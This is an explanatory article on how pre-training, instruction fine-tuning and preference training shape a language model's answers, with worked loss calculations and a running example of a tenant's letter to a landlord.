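# Why pre-training and instruction fine-tuning do not settle which answers a language model should prefer

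## What each training stage gives a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which developers build in stages. They first train the network on a very large amount of text (pre-training), then on requests paired with example answers (instruction fine-tuning), and then, usually, on judgements that one answer is better than another (preference training). After the first two stages, a model writes fluently, has learned many facts and can carry out most ordinary requests, but those stages do not settle which of the many possible answers to a request it should give.

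### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In English, most common words are single tokens. Words in other languages break into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. A vocabulary might contain 50,000 tokens, though some contain more than twice that.

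At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, after "so long and thanks for", "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. This is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers. If the program draws "all", the most likely next token is "the", at 0.77, so the probability of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Sampling continues until the model produces a special end token or, according to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, until the text fills the context window, the longest text the model can handle.

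The same multiplication gives the probability of a whole answer. Write x for the prompt and y for an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the end marker included:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model that predicts one token at a time also defines a probability distribution over complete answers of every length. Calvin University's course notes, *376 Unit 1*, start with this distribution, defining a language model as a distribution over sequences of tokens that covers every possible document. The individual probabilities are tiny. Even a very predictable answer of 100 tokens, where each token has a 90% chance given the ones before it, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. It is therefore more useful to compare the probabilities of different answers than to look at each one alone.

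### The size of the choice

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ strings of exactly 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Nearly all of them are gibberish. But even if only two tokens at each position kept the text sensible, there would still be 2¹⁰⁰ sensible strings, or about 10³⁰, and 100 tokens is a short answer. The definition of a language model sets no upper limit on length, but in practice the context window does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of fully open models, gives their context window as about 65,000 tokens.

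Suppose a tenant gives a model this prompt: "My lease says the deposit is returned within 30 days. It has been 45. Write to my landlord." The model might produce any of these four letters.

- **A** is short, polite and correct. It cites the 30-day term, points out that 45 days have passed and asks for the money.
- **B** is also correct, but it is three times as long and opens by flattering the user.
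- **C** gives the lease's limit as 90 days.
- **D** contains a threat of violence against the landlord.

All four letters are fluent and on task, since each is written to the landlord about the deposit. Most people would pick A. C gets wrong a fact that the tenant had just supplied, and sending D could bring in the police. B is only tiresome, and some users may like it. Each letter also represents a huge number of similar wordings, so saying that a model favours A means that sampling from it produces letters like A more often than letters like the others.

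### Pre-training

Jurafsky and Martin compare pre-training to a game that Claude Shannon used to study how predictable English is. One player guesses a hidden text piece by piece, and the other gives the right answer after each miss. In pre-training, the text is a large part of the web, along with books and code. The correction is a small change to the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) that makes the actual next token more probable. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert estimates that pre-training usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much text as they use.

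Learning to predict words teaches a model more than word order, because good predictions often depend on other knowledge. To complete "The square root of 4 is", a model needs some arithmetic, and to complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", it needs to have learned Virginia Woolf's name. Jurafsky and Martin also list a less welcome example, in which a model sees many sentences that begin "The professor said that" and continue with "he", and may learn by the same process to associate professors with men.

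This stage produces a base model, which continues documents, and in a document a question is not always followed by its answer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the pre-trained GPT-3, which may continue "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as if the question were on an exam paper. A base model that receives the tenant's message could plausibly write the letter, carry on as the tenant and complain about the boiler, or switch to a stranger on a housing forum who recommends a lawyer.

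### Fine-tuning on one task, then on many

Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller and more selective set of texts. For years, developers normally fine-tuned a model for one task at a time. To get a summarizer, for example, a developer collected articles with their summaries and trained the model further until it predicted the summary well from the article. Sun and Dredze (2024) used this approach in *Amuro & Char* for summarization and several other tasks, with 6,000 training examples for each.

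Fine-tuning a model on one kind of task can make it worse at others. When Sun and Dredze fine-tuned a small open model on classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, its scores on writing tasks fell by 61% on average. Fine-tuning on writing tasks did not cause a comparable drop in classification scores. A model fine-tuned only to summarize also takes only an article as input, although people want different kinds of summary. Slides from a Berkeley course on language processing (2026) mention a full-page summary, one for a ten-year-old and one short enough to post on social media.

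Instruction fine-tuning deals with this by putting the request into words and training on many tasks at once. Yang's *Lecture 7*, from a Stanford course, presents it as ordinary fine-tuning scaled up and tested on tasks left out of the training set. One collection Yang describes, Super-NaturalInstructions, has more than 1,600 tasks and 3 million examples. Each example pairs a request with a demonstration, which is an answer for the model to reproduce. Training still uses next-token prediction, but only the answer's tokens count, as the RLHF Book chapter explains, so this stage does not train the model to predict what users will type.

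People write some demonstrations by hand. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a multilingual collection called Aya, for which about 3,000 volunteers wrote 204,000 demonstrations. This is slow and expensive, so developers also convert existing datasets with templates or have another language model write the answers. By Lambert's rough figures, InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 demonstrations in 2022, and the open model Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024. For the tenant's prompt, a demonstration would be the request followed by one letter, which would look like A if the person who wrote it was good at writing such letters.

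### Preference training

A comparison is a judgement that one answer to a prompt is better than another. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer explains how Rayleigh scattering affects short wavelengths, while the other refers vaguely to light and "the atmosphere and stuff", and an annotator picks the first. The annotator can be a person or another language model. Preference training uses many such judgements to make better answers more probable relative to worse ones, either through a separate model that scores answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO).

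Every judgement enters the data in the same form, as a chosen answer and a rejected one, whatever the reason for it. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024), since replaced, lists quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy among the criteria that reviewers apply. An annotator who prefers A to B is probably thinking of length and flattery. Between A and C the reason is accuracy, and between A and D it is harm.

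Many developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes the ones that pass more probable. This works well for mathematics and code, and also for formal requirements such as a word limit or a required phrase. A program could easily confirm that the letter to the landlord has fewer than 150 words and contains the number 45, but it is harder to write a program that checks whether the tone is right.

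### The order in practice

Olmo 3 is a real example of this sequence. Ettinger and colleagues pre-trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material ("midtraining"), and then on long documents in a shorter run. Post-training followed, with instruction fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the first version of their largest reasoning model, the stages up to the base model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine days.

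Training stages can overlap, and developers sometimes reorder or skip them. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into midtraining, so their base model had already been trained on requests with answers before fine-tuning began. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, follows OLMo 2 through instruction fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning. In Apertus 1.5, another open model, reinforcement learning came before DPO. One experimental line of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, developers often leave out preference training when they build models for agent work or for reasoning problems whose answers, unlike the letter to the landlord, can be checked against a key.

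### Knowing, doing and ranking

According to *What Broke & Why*, a language model gets knowledge from pre-training, the right shape of answer from instruction fine-tuning, and taste from preference training. The stages overlap more than this suggests, since demonstrations can also teach facts and pre-training text is full of questions with answers. Still, the distinction between knowledge, shape and taste is sound, though easy to lose because a good answer needs all three at once.

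A model can have learned a fact and still not do the task. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to the base model Llama 3.1 405B, which answers George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

A model may also be able to do a task without tending to do it well. Yang's lecture includes a news story about a magnitude 4.2 earthquake in San Francisco and some rival summaries of it. One reports minor property damage and no injuries, while another reports massive damage. Both have the form of a summary, and the same skill can produce both. Likewise, letter D takes as much command of English and letter-writing as letter A. Letter C need not result from missing information, because the 30-day limit is in the prompt, and a model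 can register it and still leave some probability on "90".

Ranking answers does not guarantee that the preferred one is correct. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin quote from a widely used set of comparisons, someone asks whether ketchup is a smoothie, given that tomatoes are fruits. The annotator rejected an answer that just said yes and chose one that admitted uncertainty but then falsely claimed that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies".

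Pre-training makes a model better at predicting existing text, and instruction fine-tuning makes it better at predicting the example answers in its training set. Neither objective uses a judgement that answer A is better than answers B, C or D, so we still need to explain what in training would make a model favour A.

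## Why the most likely text is not the preferred text

Nothing in the pre-training loss would make a model favour letter A. Always taking the model's most probable answer does not fix this, and neither does training a larger model. But base models can often tell better answers from worse ones when prompted in the right way, so part of the missing ranking may already be in the model without affecting what it writes.

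### What the loss rewards

Pre-training follows maximum likelihood, the rule that gives the observed text the highest possible probability. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), which proposes an alternative, still describes next-token prediction as the fundamental training objective of modern language models. For a collection of texts C and a model q, the loss is

L(q) = −Σ log q(y), with the sum running over every text y in C

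The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its negative logarithm is a sum of penalties, one for each token. In the earlier example, "so long and thanks for" continues with "all" at a probability of 0.44, which gives a penalty of −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the text continues with "that", at 0.08, the penalty is 2.53 nats. The penalty depends only on the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, not on whether the sentence was true or well written.

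Now let p(y) be the share of the collection that consists of text y. The average loss per text splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text itself, −Σ p(y) log p(y), and does not depend on the model. The other part of the loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the text distribution p to the model q, Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)], which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Minimizing the loss is therefore the same as minimizing the forward KL, as Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. A model that did this perfectly would produce good and bad text in the proportions found in the data.

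Forward KL divergence weights each text y by its probability in the data, p(y). A model therefore incurs a large loss if it gives common text a low probability, however bad that text is, and an infinite loss if it gives zero probability to text that does occur.

Suppose that 60% of the replies to some question in the training data are mediocre, 30% are wrong and 10% are expert, and ignore differences within each kind. A model that matches these shares has a loss of 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.90 nats. A model that gives expert replies 90% of the time, and mediocre and wrong replies 5% each, has a loss of 0.6 × 3.00 + 0.3 × 3.00 + 0.1 × 0.11, or 2.71 nats.

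| Model | Mediocre | Wrong | Expert | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the data | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Splits evenly | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 |
| Favours mediocre replies | 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.26 |
| Favours expert replies | 5% | 5% | 90% | 2.71 |

Most people would choose the last model, but its loss is three times that of the first. Even a model that treats the three kinds alike has a lower loss. Further pre-training on the same data would push the last model back towards 60/30/10.

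The proportions depend on context. Replies in a physics journal are better than replies in a comment thread, and a good model learns a separate mixture for each. A prompt that looks like the start of a careful document tends to get a more careful continuation. But within each context, the loss is lowest when the model matches the mixture, and the tenant's message looks much more like a housing forum post than the start of a legal handbook.

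### Taking the most probable answer

If sampling gives a mediocre reply six times out of ten, a developer might try taking the most probable reply instead of drawing one at random. In the example, this gives a mediocre reply every time. The result can be even worse with real text, because the model assigns probabilities to exact strings rather than to kinds of reply. Each extra token multiplies a string's probability by a number below one, so short strings have a large advantage. The predictable 100-token answer from the previous section has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. If the model gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to stopping immediately, the empty answer is 38 times as probable as that one.

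Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often this happens in machine translation. Translation programs normally use beam search, which keeps only a few of the most probable partial translations at each step and so can miss the most probable complete one. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search that always finds it. Since every further token lowers a translation's probability, their program can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than a complete one it has found. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English–German model.

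For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable German translation was the empty string. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a 0 to 100 measure of overlap with a human translation. Beam search scored 30.3, but it failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and its higher score depended on those failures. The problem was worse for longer sentences, and for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens the most probable translation was empty. With a larger and better-tuned model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of all sentences.

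Length accounts for much of this. On about half of the test set, Stahlberg and Byrne forced the exact search to match the length of beam search's translation, and both scored 37.0 BLEU. When they forced it to match the length of the human translation instead, it scored 37.9. So among translations of equal length, the most probable one was usually reasonable. These were also small translation models, so the percentages are weak evidence about modern chatbots, but multiplying token probabilities favours short strings in any model that does it.

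Even with a perfect model, the most probable text can be quite unlike the text that people normally write. Meister and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, the single most probable sequence is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet nobody expects to see 100 heads, because vastly more sequences have roughly 60.

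Meister and colleagues tested a hypothesis that follows from this, namely that text which people find human-like has information content close to the model's entropy. The information content of a text y is −log q(y), so less probable texts have more of it, and the model's entropy is the average information content of texts sampled from it. The researchers generated stories with a version of GPT-2 and news summaries with BART, using seven decoding methods (rules for choosing text from the model's probabilities). Five annotators rated 200 examples for each method and task on a scale from 0 to 7, judging stories for fluency and naturalness, and summaries for quality and accuracy.

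In the story results, the information content of both the human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the model's entropy. The worst-rated texts mostly had much less information, meaning they were too probable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher average ratings than texts outside that range.

The experiment shows that very predictable text is bad, but it barely tests whether very surprising text is, because fewer than 5% of the texts were less probable than the favoured range. The finding also doesn't give a way to pick the best answer, since most randomly sampled text has an information content near the entropy, whatever its faults. Suppose the model gives "30" a probability of 0.9 at the crucial point in the tenant's letter and "90" a probability of 0.05. Replacing "30" with "90" makes a correct letter wrong, but changes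 its information content by only about three nats, which is little in a letter of 150 tokens.

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, asked what happens after preference training. Their starting point is that an ideal model trained by RLHF reweights the original model q by a reward r:

q₊(y) ∝ q(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here β sets how much the reward counts. Taking logarithms gives log q₊ = log q + r/β plus a constant. The average of log q₊ is nearly the same for any large batch of answers sampled from q₊. So a batch with a higher average log-probability under the original model q must have a lower average reward.

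To check this, they took a version of Llama 2 7B trained by RLHF and sampled two answers to each of 1,000 prompts under 25 sampling settings. They then resampled these 50,000 answers into large batches. Across batches, the correlation between average log-probability under the original model and average reward was −0.93. Across single answers, the rank correlation was positive, at 0.38, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. A more probable answer is somewhat more likely to be a good one, but a sampling setting that shifts all of the model's output towards text that was more probable under the original model lowers the average reward. The −0.93 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the batches reuse the same answers and the trade-off follows almost directly from the formula. Quality here is also a reward model's score, not a person's opinion. Still, the study shows that probability remains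 a poor substitute for preference even in a model that has had preference training.

### Why a larger model inherits the problem

A larger model with more data usually gets closer to the minimum of the loss, which in the example is at 60% mediocre, 30% wrong and 10% expert replies. A small model that has learned these proportions badly might give 50% mediocre, 20% wrong and 30% expert replies, with a loss of 1.02 nats. As training lowers the loss to 0.90, expert replies fall from 30% to 10%. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the general point that making a model larger does not in itself make it better at following a user's intent. They argued that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely.

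The best-known early evidence comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, and some people answer them wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions test for imitative falsehoods, the paper's term for false answers that have a high likelihood in the training data. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative.

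The best model tested in the TruthfulQA paper, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

Two features of the test exaggerate the effect of size. "No comment" counts as truthful, so a small model can score well by being uninformative, and larger models did give more informative answers. Lin and colleagues also discarded candidate questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which biased the test against that model. But they didn't filter the questions against GPT-Neo/J, which showed the same trend. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models were more truthful in every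 family. The larger models had learned more facts and more superstitions, and the original questions brought out the superstitions.

Prompting helped less than the 58% suggests, because the prompt had a large effect on how often GPT-3 was truthful but not on how often it was both truthful and informative. The best model was both on 21% of the questions, compared with 87% for the human participant.

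These results come from 2021 models, and later work does not support a general rule that larger models are less truthful. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) found that the GPT-4 base model was slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and that a large improvement came only after RLHF. This fits the view that TruthfulQA scores depend more on which answers a model favours than on what it has learned, especially as RLHF made no difference on average to GPT-4's multiple-choice exam results. But *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% after fine-tuning and RLHF, mostly because of the fine-tuning on demonstrations.

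*HalluLens* (2025), a newer benchmark for false statements, warns that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date. OpenAI also did not check whether GPT-4's post-training data contained any TruthfulQA questions.

More recent work looks at long answers instead of trick questions. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured the share of unsupported factual claims at the start and end of answers from three model families, most of them already fine-tuned to follow instructions. On one benchmark, LongFact++, 63% of claims at the start were unsupported for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and 11% for the largest (32 billion). By the end of the answer, the share had risen by 14% of its starting value in the small model and by 153% in the large one.

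The large model was more reliable than the small one throughout, although it deteriorated faster. The figures imply that unsupported claims went from 63% to about 72% in the small model and from 11% to about 28% in the large one. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is therefore true only of how fast they deteriorate. The way errors spread does carry over from the older work. A false sentence becomes part of the text that the model has to continue. In mixed answers, an unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported too, by a factor that rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

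Greater scale has made models better informed and, on most measures, more accurate. But it has not changed the target of the pre-training loss, so models are still trained to predict falsehoods that are common in the training text.

### What a base model can tell when asked

Web text contains reviews, corrections, exam marks and arguments about who was right. A model that predicts these well must have learned something about what people consider a good answer. In the example, a perfect model of the text would produce expert replies only 10% of the time, even though it could accurately predict what readers would say about each kind of reply. When a program samples an answer, it uses the probability of the answer given the question, not the probability that readers would praise it.

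Some evidence for this comes from multiple-choice questions, where the prompt lists the candidate answers. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the base model's confidence in each option generally matched how often that option was correct, and post-training made the match worse.

In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended answers, which have no answer key. They showed the base model Qwen3-4B a few worked examples, then had it answer requests and score its own answers from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 scored the same answers. On one set of prompts, GPT-5.4's score was among the base model's five most probable digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five digits chosen at random. The average error was about two points.

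This is well above chance, but a model that had learned only that most answers get middling scores would also beat 50%. The base model was weaker on very good and very bad answers, which matter most for choosing between answers. An older base model, Llama-3-8B, made less accurate predictions. The judges were all language models, so the study does not show agreement with people. The data used to train base models before any fine-tuning may also include requests with answers, as Olmo 3's did, in which case their judgement does not come from ordinary web text alone.

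A language model's answers depend heavily on how one asks. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 base models three tasks: spotting false answers to TruthfulQA questions, spotting wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Even with a carefully optimized prompt, the models often did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues then had each model label a set of examples. Their program searched for labels that the model could each predict from the others and that did not contradict one another, as they would if each of two replies were labelled better than the other. They then fine-tuned the model on these labels.

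| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| True or false answers (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Right or wrong solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Better of two replies (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label for each pair) |

The labels came from the model, so most of the ability to tell the answers apart must already have been in it. On TruthfulQA, where GPT-3 had repeated many superstitions, a base model from 2024 could tell true answers from false ones about nine times out of ten. The 68% for pairs of replies is much lower, but people also disagree about such pairs, and the correct choice here was the majority vote of four annotators.

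*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) uses a model's internal activity to pick out true answers, and on every dataset tested this worked better than choosing the answer with the highest likelihood. The models were chat models, so post-training may partly explain the result. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. Most classifiers carried over from one kind of truth to another, for example from facts to logic, but they failed on lies told to please the user. A classifier trained on all the kinds together did well. Models seem to encode truth, but a method that detects it in one setting can miss it in another.

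If the model already has the ranking, a developer can try to use it without further training, for example by prompting for an answer that readers would praise. Suppose that 10% of the model's replies are expert, 60% mediocre and 30% wrong, and that readers praise 90% of the expert replies, 20% of the mediocre ones and 10% of the wrong ones. A model that follows the prompt perfectly then gives expert replies 37.5% of the time, almost four times as often as before, but still gives mediocre ones 50% of the time and wrong ones 12.5% of the time. The developer can also generate ten answers with the original prompt and have the model choose the best. At least one of the ten will be expert 65% of the time, but this takes ten times as much generation and depends on the model's ability to recognize the best answer.

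Wen and colleagues had the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on the labels, and then used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. When scored by another reward model, this assistant matched, on average, one trained with human labels. The preferences came from pre-training, but they affected the assistant's answers only after they had been turned into comparisons and used for training.

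The same method did no better than guessing when the preference was arbitrary. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems, decided that the better poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model which was better without telling it the rule. A base model may well be able to tell that the tenant should not send letter D, which threatens violence. Whether this tenant would prefer the short letter A or the flattering letter B is more like the poem preference, because nothing in the pre-training text records it.

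## What instruction fine-tuning teaches and what its loss cannot tell apart

Fine-tuning on demonstrations like letter A makes similar letters more probable. But the training data contain no letters like B, C or D labeled as bad, so how probable those letters become depends on how the loss and the update affect text absent from the data.

### One training step

The training program joins the prompt and the demonstration into one sequence and runs the model over it. At each position in the letter, the model predicts the next token from the prompt and the demonstration up to that point. If the model would have opened with "Hello" and the demonstration has "Dear", the next prediction still follows "Dear". Researchers call this teacher forcing. The loss is the same sum of penalties as in pre-training, with x for the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the demonstration's tokens:

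L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with the sum running over the answer's tokens only

The program then changes the weights to reduce this loss. The model gives each token a score and converts the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) builds on the fact that, with softmax, the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is the model's prediction minus the target.

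Suppose that after "within" the model gives "30" a probability of 0.5, "90" 0.3 and "60" 0.2. The target is 1 for "30" and 0 for everything else. The update changes each score by its target minus its probability, multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 1, the score of "30" rises by 0.5 and the scores of "90" and "60" fall by 0.3 and 0.2, so the probabilities become 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. Real steps are far smaller. The program can change the scores only by changing the weights, and the model uses the same weights for every other text, so a step that makes one letter more likely affects many others.

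### What carries over to new requests

Much of what a model learns from instruction fine-tuning carries over to new types of task. In 2021 it was still unclear whether a model fine-tuned on some tasks would follow instructions for others. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* with FLAN, a model of 137 billion parameters. They took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten instruction templates for each, some of which reversed the task, such as by asking the model to write a film review instead of rating one. They then grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and kept whole clusters out of fine-tuning. For example, a model tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another had not been fine-tuned on any dataset of that type.

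FLAN did better than its base model on most datasets, and it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 when neither had examples in the prompt. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) stressed the importance of many different prompts and reported similar generalization for a model called T0, which often outperformed models many times its size.

Wei and colleagues also trained a version without instructions, on inputs and outputs alone, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court.", and it did much worse on the unseen tasks. Performance on those tasks improved as they added clusters to the training, and had not levelled off at seven. But FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that amounted to finishing a sentence or paragraph, presumably because a base model needs no instruction to continue a text. Tuning also made models of 8 billion parameters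 or fewer worse at unseen tasks, though developers have since tuned much smaller ones, such as the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

FLAN's fine-tuning used 30,000 updates of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens. That is about a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion tokens in the base model's pre-training data. From so little data, the model probably learned to recognize from the wording of a request which of its existing abilities to use, and to answer in the expected form. It is unlikely to have learned translation or reading comprehension at this stage.

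Two studies from 2026 looked for such changes inside models. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured interactions, which are combinations of words in a prompt that together raise or lower the probability of the answer. It counted an interaction as reliable only if a second model had it too. In models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, about the first 1,000 updates mostly removed unreliable interactions that cancelled one another out. Later updates mostly added new interactions of the same kind, while the gap between training and test loss widened. Reliable new interactions were rare, but the method would miss anything that the training had taught to one model alone.

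*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared the model's internal activity before and after. The raw activity hardly changed direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 (1 means identical directions). Chopra then passed it through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. Similarity between these features before and after fine-tuning was as low as 0.557, and some of the features that changed were unrelated to the task. The autoencoder was trained on the model before fine-tuning, so some of the drop may come from a poor fit to the new activity.

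Both studies started from models that already followed instructions, so they tested further fine-tuning rather than the step from base model to assistant. With that limitation, they support the reading of FLAN above. Chopra's result also shows that the training disturbs things that none of the examples were about.

Most of FLAN's test tasks had a known right answer, but the many ways of wording an answer still caused trouble. For yes-or-no questions, a program could compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", but a model might give the word "yes" a low probability because it spread its probability over a dozen ways of saying yes. Wei and colleagues solved this by adding the list of permitted answers to the prompt. The same fix wouldn't work for the tenant's request, because nobody can list every acceptable letter.

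### Errors that matter and errors that do not

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) names three causes of the gap between imitating human text and producing what people judge to be good. The paper used human comparisons to improve summaries, but the causes apply to other tasks too. First, the loss does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing between synonyms. Second, it rewards the model for putting probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. Third, a model in use has to continue its own text, which can differ from the text it saw in training.

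Take a demonstration with the sentence "The lease says the deposit will be returned within 30 days." Suppose that at "returned" the model splits its probability evenly between "returned" and "repaid", and that at "30" it splits it evenly between "30" and the false "90". Each word then costs −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats. The two updates are the same size as well, since each raises the score of the demonstration's word by 0.5 and lowers the alternative by 0.5. Now compare two models that have each settled one of these choices:

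| Model | Probability of "returned" | Probability of "30" | Loss on the two words | Letters with a false time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the verb | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.693 nats | 50% |
| Certain of the number | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.693 nats | 0% |

The loss is identical, although the first model writes a useless letter half the time and the second never does.

Many demonstrations together distinguish the two uncertainties, because every good letter copies the time limit from its prompt, while some writers use "returned" and others "repaid". A model that fitted the demonstrations perfectly would assign all the probability to the correct number but split it between the two verbs, which is what the tenant needs. The objection therefore applies to real models rather than to a perfect fit, because real models always have some loss left to remove and the loss gives no reason to remove the harmful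 part first.

Suppose the model has learned to give "30" a probability of 0.95 and "90" the rest. Raising "30" to 0.99 would cut false limits from 5% of letters to 1% and lower the loss by 0.041 nats. Learning enough of a writer's habits to raise "returned" from 0.50 to 0.52 would lower the loss by about as much. A letter has many such choices of wording and only a few facts. Forty even choices between synonyms add 27.7 nats to the loss, while a number at 0.95 adds 0.05, so nearly all of the measured loss comes from differences that the tenant would not notice.

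Developers can give some tokens more weight than others. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of post-training methods, describes two techniques. One drops tokens that contribute little to the model's updates, and the other multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives it. In the example, the second technique would halve both penalties and leave them equal. Someone would have to decide that "30" should count for more because a false number could cost the tenant the deposit, since the demonstration does not contain that judgement.

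### The effect of poor demonstrations

Human-written answers are often mediocre. Stiennon and colleagues found that on a standard collection of news articles, their labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary models usually learn from. On Reddit posts, the labellers gave the top score for overall quality to 23% of the human summaries and 20% of those from a model fine-tuned to imitate them. The top score was hard to earn, but the model had nearly matched its examples, so imitating them more closely could not have made its summaries much better.

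Suppose one in ten demonstrations for requests like the tenant's resembles letter B, with its flattery and padding, and the rest resemble letter A. The loss is lowest when the model writes letters like B 10% of the time, for the same reason that pre-training made it reproduce mediocre replies. Reducing that share to 1% would raise the average loss by 0.14 nats per letter.

The update shows how training enforces this. In a simplified case, A and B are single choices and the model gives B a probability of 1%. Out of ten demonstrations, the nine like A each push the model towards A by 0.01, because it already gave A a probability of 99%. The one like B pushes it towards B by 0.99. These pushes balance only when B's probability reaches 10%, with nine pushes of 0.1 against one of 0.9. An example pushes hardest when the model gives it a low probability, whether that is because the example is unusually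 bad or unusually good.

The obvious remedy is to remove the poor demonstrations, but this requires someone who can recognize them. *RIFT* (2026) keeps them and gives every answer a score. Training then raises the probability of answers with positive scores and lowers the probability of those with negative scores. Lowering probabilities can make training unstable, so the method needs extra care. The scores also add information that no demonstration contains, which already makes the method a form of preference training.

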